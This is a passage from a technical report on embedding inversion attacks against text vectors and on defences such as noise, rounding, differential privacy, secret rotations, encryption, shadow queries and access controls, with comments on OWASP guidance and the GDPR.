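In the 2023 test, Vec2Text had been trained only on clean vectors. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied what an attacker who expects the noise could do. This attacker never sees a clean vector, but can submit text to the noisy encoder and knows or can estimate the noise level.

They first worked out why Vec2Text fails. It corrects its guesses by comparing two vectors, and now each has its own noise:

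observed difference = (z − z′) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

Here z is the clean vector of the hidden text, z′ is the clean vector of the guess, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the two noise terms. As the guess improves, the first bracket shrinks but the second does not. Subtracting one random error from another also increases the typical error by a factor of √2, from 0.28 to 0.39 for a 768-number vector with noise of 0.01. The later corrections are therefore mostly responses to noise.

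Wang and colleagues therefore added a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean vector, and applied it to both sides of the comparison. Training a denoiser normally requires clean examples. They avoided this by using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a statistical result from 1981 that estimates the denoiser's average error from noisy vectors alone if the noise is Gaussian and its strength is known. They trained the denoiser together with the inversion model so that the denoiser would preserve the details that matter for wording.

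The table gives BLEU scores for texts of up to 32 tokens. GTE is a second open encoder, with a different design from GTR's.

| Attack | GTR | GTE |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on vectors without noise | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Vec2Text on noisy vectors | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Vec2Text retrained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Vec2Text with the denoiser, on noisy vectors | 48.8 | 31.5 |

With GTR, the denoiser recovered 78% of the BLEU score that the attacker would have had without noise. Retraining Vec2Text on noisy vectors (third row) raised BLEU only from 13.5 to 19.2, so a defender who tried only that attack might have concluded that the noise worked. Defences need to be tested against attackers who know about them and design attacks around them. The shuffled page vectors in the image experiments also looked safe until researchers worked out how to restore their order.

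Stronger noise does not make the defence effective. The model trained for noise of 0.01 still scored 39.7 when the noise was 0.02. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* reports that noise of 0.02 reduces search quality by 15% on a collection of scientific abstracts.

Unlike the earlier inversion experiments, the study also tested harmful text directly. On toxic prompts from a source that the model hadn't trained on, BLEU was 72 with noise and 81 without. Most of these prompts were under 30 tokens, so the results don't show whether anyone could recover pages of harmful instructions. The researchers also didn't measure how well the model could guess such prompts without a vector. On medical exam questions, BLEU was 49 with noise. On longer news items it was only 8 with noise, but even without noise it was only 10.

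ZSinvert, which involves no training on the encoder, did much worse. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it withstands noise unless there is enough to harm search. When Wang and colleagues ran it on noisy vectors, its BLEU score was about 1. It found text whose vector was close to the target but that shared few words with the original, so at best it recovers the general meaning from noisy vectors.

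### Rounding the numbers

Rounding is easier to apply than noise because it has no strength setting to tune. In one common form, a program scales each vector so that its largest number becomes 127, rounds each number to a whole number, and reverses the scaling before a search. Each number then takes 8 bits to store. Seputis and colleagues measured the effect on GTR vectors from five collections.

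| Collection | Search quality before | After | BLEU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| SciFact (science) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |

Search quality barely changed, but the protection varied by dataset. BLEU fell by two-thirds on ArguAna but by only a quarter on Quora. Quora's questions are the shortest texts, so their vectors may hold more surplus detail, but the study didn't test this.

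Seputis and colleagues used a decoder that had not been trained on rounded vectors. They acknowledge that an attacker could train one on such vectors or try to restore the detail lost in rounding, but nobody seems to have published a test of either approach.

An adapted decoder would probably do better. The capacity count showed that the rounded vector still has ample room for a short text, and rounding changes the numbers very little. If the largest number in a vector is 0.2, rounding moves no number by more than 0.0008. Random noise of 0.001 typically moves the numbers further than that, and it cut BLEU by only 10%. The much larger drop from rounding on ArguAna may mean that rounding disrupted the decoder more than it removed information. Until someone tests that, rounding is an easy extra precaution but shouldn't be relied on.

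### Differential privacy

Ordinary noise comes with no promise about future attacks. Differential privacy offers one. It is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a random process can reveal about the input. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, use the "local" version, in which the data's owner randomises each vector before sharing it. For any two texts x and x′, and any set of possible outputs O, the process M must satisfy

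Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. If ε is 0, the output reveals nothing about which of two texts went in. If ε is 1, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely with one text as with the other. This limit holds whatever decoder an attacker uses.

The definition demands too much for search, because it applies to all pairs of texts. A vector that can hardly distinguish "Anna has diabetes" from "The train leaves at noon" is useless for finding either. Researchers therefore often relax the limit for texts that are far apart, replacing e^ε with

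e^(ε × d(x, x′))

where d is the distance between the two texts' vectors.

When the invented vectors from the start of the report are scaled to length 1, "Anna has diabetes" is 0.20 away from "Anna is diabetic" and 1.41 away from the sentence about the train. With a budget of 10, the limit is a factor of about 7.5 for the first pair and 1.4 million for the second. The relaxed guarantee therefore makes the exact wording uncertain but gives the topic almost no protection.

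Tsai and colleagues measured how much usefulness embeddings lose when Laplace noise is added, a standard way of meeting the relaxed guarantee. In the table, leakage is Vec2Text's accuracy at recovering names and other sensitive words. Usefulness is the score on each collection's task, which for STS12 is judging whether sentences are similar and for FiQA is searching financial texts. All figures are percentages.

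| Budget (ε) | STS12 leakage | STS12 usefulness | FiQA leakage | FiQA usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60.1 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 33.6 |
| 40 | 48.5 | 74.0 | 68.9 | 33.5 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 60.7 | 35.2 | 21.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 29.3 | 12.6 | 10.6 |

A budget of 20 removed roughly a third of the leakage with little loss of search quality. Lower budgets gave more protection but made search much worse. On the financial texts, a budget of 10 cut leakage by more than half and search quality by a third.

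These figures depend on the attack. With a budget of 5 on STS12, a simple model that only predicts which words are present recovered 19% of the sensitive words, while Vec2Text recovered 7%. Without protection, Vec2Text did better than the simple model. None of the three attacks in the study used a denoiser like the one in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*.

Budgets are also hard to compare between studies. The formula for Laplace noise gives an average noise length of 768/ε for a 768-number vector, or about 77 for a budget of 10. In the 2023 experiment, noise of length 2.8 was enough to ruin search. The vectors in the table remained useful, so either they or the noise must have been on a different scale. Customers therefore learn very little from an advertised privacy budget if the company doesn't state the scale.

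Tsai and colleagues propose a method that learns which numbers in the vector are most closely tied to something the owner wants to hide, such as symptoms, and adds more of the noise to those numbers. With a budget of 10 on STS12, leakage was 19.3% and usefulness 65.3%, both slightly better than with ordinary noise. On hospital notes, the method reduced the recovery of diseases from 70% to 18% and of the patient's sex from 88% to 28%. Ordinary noise reduced them to 23% and 43%.

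The selective method has a weakness that these scores don't measure. It adds almost no noise to numbers it treats as harmless. By the paper's formulas, the exponent in the guarantee can be up to 1,000 times larger for a change in those numbers, so the guarantee gives no meaningful protection to sensitive information that the method missed.

### Secret transformations

An owner can also change every vector by a secret rule. The simplest rule multiplies all the numbers by the same secret factor. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* points out that anyone can undo this by scaling each vector to length 1. For example, multiplying (2, 3, 6) by 10 gives (20, 30, 60), but both become the same vector when scaled to length 1.

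A secret rotation is better. It turns all the vectors by the same amount in many dimensions, so every individual number changes. If R is the rotation, then for any two vectors a and b

(Ra) · (Rb) = a · b

Applying the same rotation to every embedding leaves the similarities between them, and therefore the search results, exactly the same, but a decoder that expects unrotated vectors fails. In *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026), rotation reduced Vec2Text's ROUGE-L from 21 to 7. The score returned to its original level once the attacker knew the rotation.

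How hard the rotation is to find remains an open question. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) studies rotations that hide token vectors from a company running a language model for someone else. It explains that the tokens could still be recovered by searching for the rotation, with the lengths of the vectors and the distances between them as clues, since rotation leaves both unchanged. Each of those vectors represents a single token, and may be easier to identify than the vector of a whole passage.

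For passages, the evidence comes from *ALGEN*, which tested WET, a watermark that passes vectors through a secret linear transformation. WET lowered ROUGE-L only from 18 to 16 with GTR and made almost no difference with another encoder. *ALGEN* already uses leaked pairs to learn to convert one encoder's vectors into another's, and the secret transformation becomes part of that conversion. Such a transformation is therefore a reasonable obstacle to a thief who has only a few vectors, but it won't stop a contractor who needs the key to process new messages.

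A transformation can also discard information permanently. *Eguard* (2024) trains a network to reduce the information a vector shares with its text while keeping the vector useful. Its tests rightly included an attacker who had trained on protected vectors. The protection was weaker on encoders that the network hadn't trained for.

### Encryption and deletion

Encryption makes a vector look like random numbers to anyone without the key. Encrypting the files protects against a thief who takes a disk or a backup, and it adds little overhead. But an ordinary search program has to decrypt the vectors before comparing them, so the hosting company's staff or an intruder on the running server may still be able to read them.

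Homomorphic encryption allows a server to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server can compute an encrypted similarity score and return it to the data's owner, who alone has the key. Morris and colleagues mention a design of this kind for text embeddings, which Kim, Lee and Oh published in 2022. The server never sees the unencrypted vectors, so a better decoder wouldn't help it. But encrypted arithmetic is much slower than ordinary arithmetic, and the server can't easily skip unpromising documents because it can't identify which vectors are close to the query. None of the inversion studies timed encrypted search on a large database.

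Encryption also helps with deletion, which often fails to remove the vector. Many vector databases link each vector to its neighbours, so that a search can move from one to the next towards the best match. Removing a vector would break these links, so the software usually marks it as deleted and hides it from searches.

Chakraborttii and colleagues stored the vectors of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, deleted 500 through the normal commands, and looked at the stored files. They found all 500 in Chroma's files. The index they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, had no working delete function. They couldn't read the files of a third system, Weaviate, but its storage grew after the deletion, which suggests the vectors were still there.

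They then ran Vec2Text on the deleted vectors. The reconstructed wording was mostly wrong, with a ROUGE-L of 21, but the method recovered 26% of the personal names and 46% of the places from 98 biographies of living people. Some of the places may have been lucky guesses. In a stricter test on 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, it recovered at least one name or place from nine of them. It recovered almost nothing from 100 notes from a real intensive-care unit.

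Their solution is to encrypt the vectors and destroy the key when someone asks for deletion. Recovery fell to 0%, and processing 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds. Any sound encryption should achieve 0%, so the protection depends on whether the key is really gone. SQLite, a common database program, left deleted keys recoverable on the disk, and the researchers recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware. Destroying a key also doesn't protect unencrypted copies made earlier.

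### Storing questions instead of documents

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* proposes replacing each document's stored vector with the vectors of ten short queries that somebody might use to find it. A language model reads the document and writes the queries. The owner embeds them, shuffles their vectors and sends them to the hosting company. When a user's question is close to one of the queries, the system looks up which document that query belongs to. The method aims to protect the text from a curious host, or from a thief who breaks into the host's database.

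The researchers ran Vec2Text on vectors of documents from ten collections, with each document cut to 32 tokens. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, a 0-to-100 measure of how many words two texts share, regardless of order.

| Protection | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| None | 91 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.01 | 40 |
| Shadow queries | 27 |
| Shadow queries, against an attacker who knows the method | 34 |

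In the last row, the attacker gathered vectors that seemed to belong to the same document, inverted them, and had a language model reconstruct the document. It was good practice to test this attack, which removed only part of the protection's advantage. The comparison with noise is less fair than it looks, because the noisy vectors were tested only against the standard version of Vec2Text.

Search quality, measured by NDCG, changed by between −0.075 and +0.038, depending on the collection. The worst result was an 18% loss on ArguAna. The owner must also store ten vectors for each document instead of one and run a language model over the whole collection. If another company runs that model, that company sees the text.

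The main weakness is that the queries can reveal sensitive information. On average, a document's ten queries together contained about 65% of its tokens. The paper's example is an abstract about a gene's role in a blood cancer, and its queries include the names of the gene, the cancer and a related protein. A good query for Anna's note might be "Anna diabetes diagnosis", which would reveal her condition. The paper measured overlap with the full document but didn't count names or other sensitive facts, so there is good evidence that the method hides a document's wording but no evidence that it hides facts such as a diagnosis.

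### Measures around the vector

The remaining measures control which text is encoded or who receives the vectors, without changing the vectors themselves. Most are recommendations that nobody has tested against inversion, but the case for several of them doesn't depend on how good decoders become.

Removing sensitive text before embedding is the protection with the clearest effect. If the hospital deletes "Anna" from a note, the vector can't reveal her name any better than the remaining words do. But the detector can miss sensitive text, and the remaining words can give away what was removed. For example, after researchers removed the usernames from the coding conversations described earlier, a program could still identify many of the people who wrote them. To let staff still search by name, the hospital could keep names in an ordinary database field with its own access rules and use the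 vectors only for the medical content.

An input check, such as one run with Amazon's ApplyGuardrail, can block the text entirely. This works for material the system shouldn't hold, such as threats, but not for patient records that staff need to search.

When no readable text is available to check, a service could instead use a classifier to inspect each vector before returning it and withhold those of harmful text. LionGuard 2 showed that a classifier can detect harmful meaning from vectors alone, and the film-review experiment suggests that a classifier could tolerate mild noise. No published experiment described here used a classifier this way to stop a leak. A classifier for harmful content would also miss private facts such as Anna's diagnosis.

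For most applications, the easiest measure is to return search results and keep the vectors on the server. A hospital clerk, for example, needs only the masked answer. This prevents ordinary users from extracting blocked text from the vectors, with almost no downside, as long as the results pass through the same filter. It doesn't protect against a hosting company or contractor, because they handle the vectors directly.

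The hospital has to decide whether those recipients may see the text. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as strictly as the raw data, as does *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. In practice, someone without permission to read a record shouldn't be able to download its vector, and deleting the record should also delete the vector, including copies in backups. The drawback is that the hospital can no longer avoid sharing the data by sending an outside company vectors instead.

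### OWASP's guidance and European law

OWASP's 2025 guidance on vector and embedding weaknesses similarly recommends detailed access controls, strict separation between the data of different groups of users, and permanent logs of what people retrieve. It also advises companies to check their data sources and to label data by sensitivity when they combine collections. None of its main recommendations involves altering the vectors. The guidance is advice from practitioners and contains no measurements of how much each step reduces inversion.

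The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention embeddings, but it covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. That technology includes published inversion tools, so an embedding of Anna's note can be personal data even though no person can read it directly.

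In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified how this works when one organization passes data to another. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a code that only the SRB could link to the name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB hadn't told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

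Lawyers call such data pseudonymised. The court held that it is personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte only if the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. But the duty to inform people about who will receive their data depends on whether the collector can identify them at the time of collection. The SRB could, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify them.

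The case concerned readable comments, so applying it to embeddings is an inference. It was decided under the EU institutions' own data rules, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. The hospital can link every vector to a patient, so the vectors are personal data for the hospital, and it should tell patients that a contractor will receive them. Whether they are personal data for the contractor would depend on what makes inversion possible, such as the length of the passages and access to the encoder. A contractor holding vectors that a public encoder produced from short, unredacted passages would struggle to argue that identifying Anna was unrealistic.

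The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay". Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that merely hiding a vector from searches may not satisfy this right, which is plausible because the data is still on the disk. They also cite European guidelines as requiring erasure to be verifiable and irreversible, but those guidelines concern requests to remove links from search engines, so they only weakly support a rule about databases.

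### The evidence for each protection

| Protection | Whom it could stop | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Someone with a standard decoder | About 2% of search quality at a level of 0.01 | Worked in 2023, but Wang and colleagues recovered 78% of the original BLEU score in 2026 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Someone with a standard decoder | Almost none | Large but uneven drops in BLEU; no known test with an adapted decoder |
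| Differential privacy | Any recipient, within the limit that the budget sets | Heavy loss of usefulness at strict settings | A mathematical guarantee, which says little about topics in its relaxed form |
| Secret scaling | Hardly anyone | Almost none | Scaling the vectors back to length 1 undoes it |
| Secret rotation | A thief with few vectors and no matching texts | Keeping the rotation secret | Weakens a standard decoder, but fails once the attacker knows the rotation |
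| Encrypted files | A thief with a disk or backup but no key | Managing keys | 0% recovery after researchers destroyed the key |
| Encrypted search | The hosting company | Much slower searches | Strong in theory; no test in the inversion studies |
| Shadow queries | A hosting company or thief who wants the exact wording | Ten vectors per document and a language model | Held up fairly well against an informed attacker; no count of sensitive facts |
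| Removing sensitive text first | Every recipient of the vector | Weaker search and missed details | Sound in principle; no direct inversion test, and remaining text can still identify people |
| Checking the input | People who submit banned material | A delay, and some wrongly blocked text | Recommended; no measurement of its effect on inversion |
| Classifying the vector | Recipients of vectors of harmful text | A separate classifier for each encoder | Good detection of harm; no test as a barrier to leaks |
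| Returning results only | Ordinary users | Almost none for most applications | Follows from withholding the vector; no experiment needed to show that users can't invert what they don't receive |
| The source text's access and deletion rules | Contractors, hosts and others without permission to read the text | Less freedom to share vectors | Recommended by researchers and in part by OWASP; Chakraborttii and colleagues showed that ordinary deletion can leave vectors behind |
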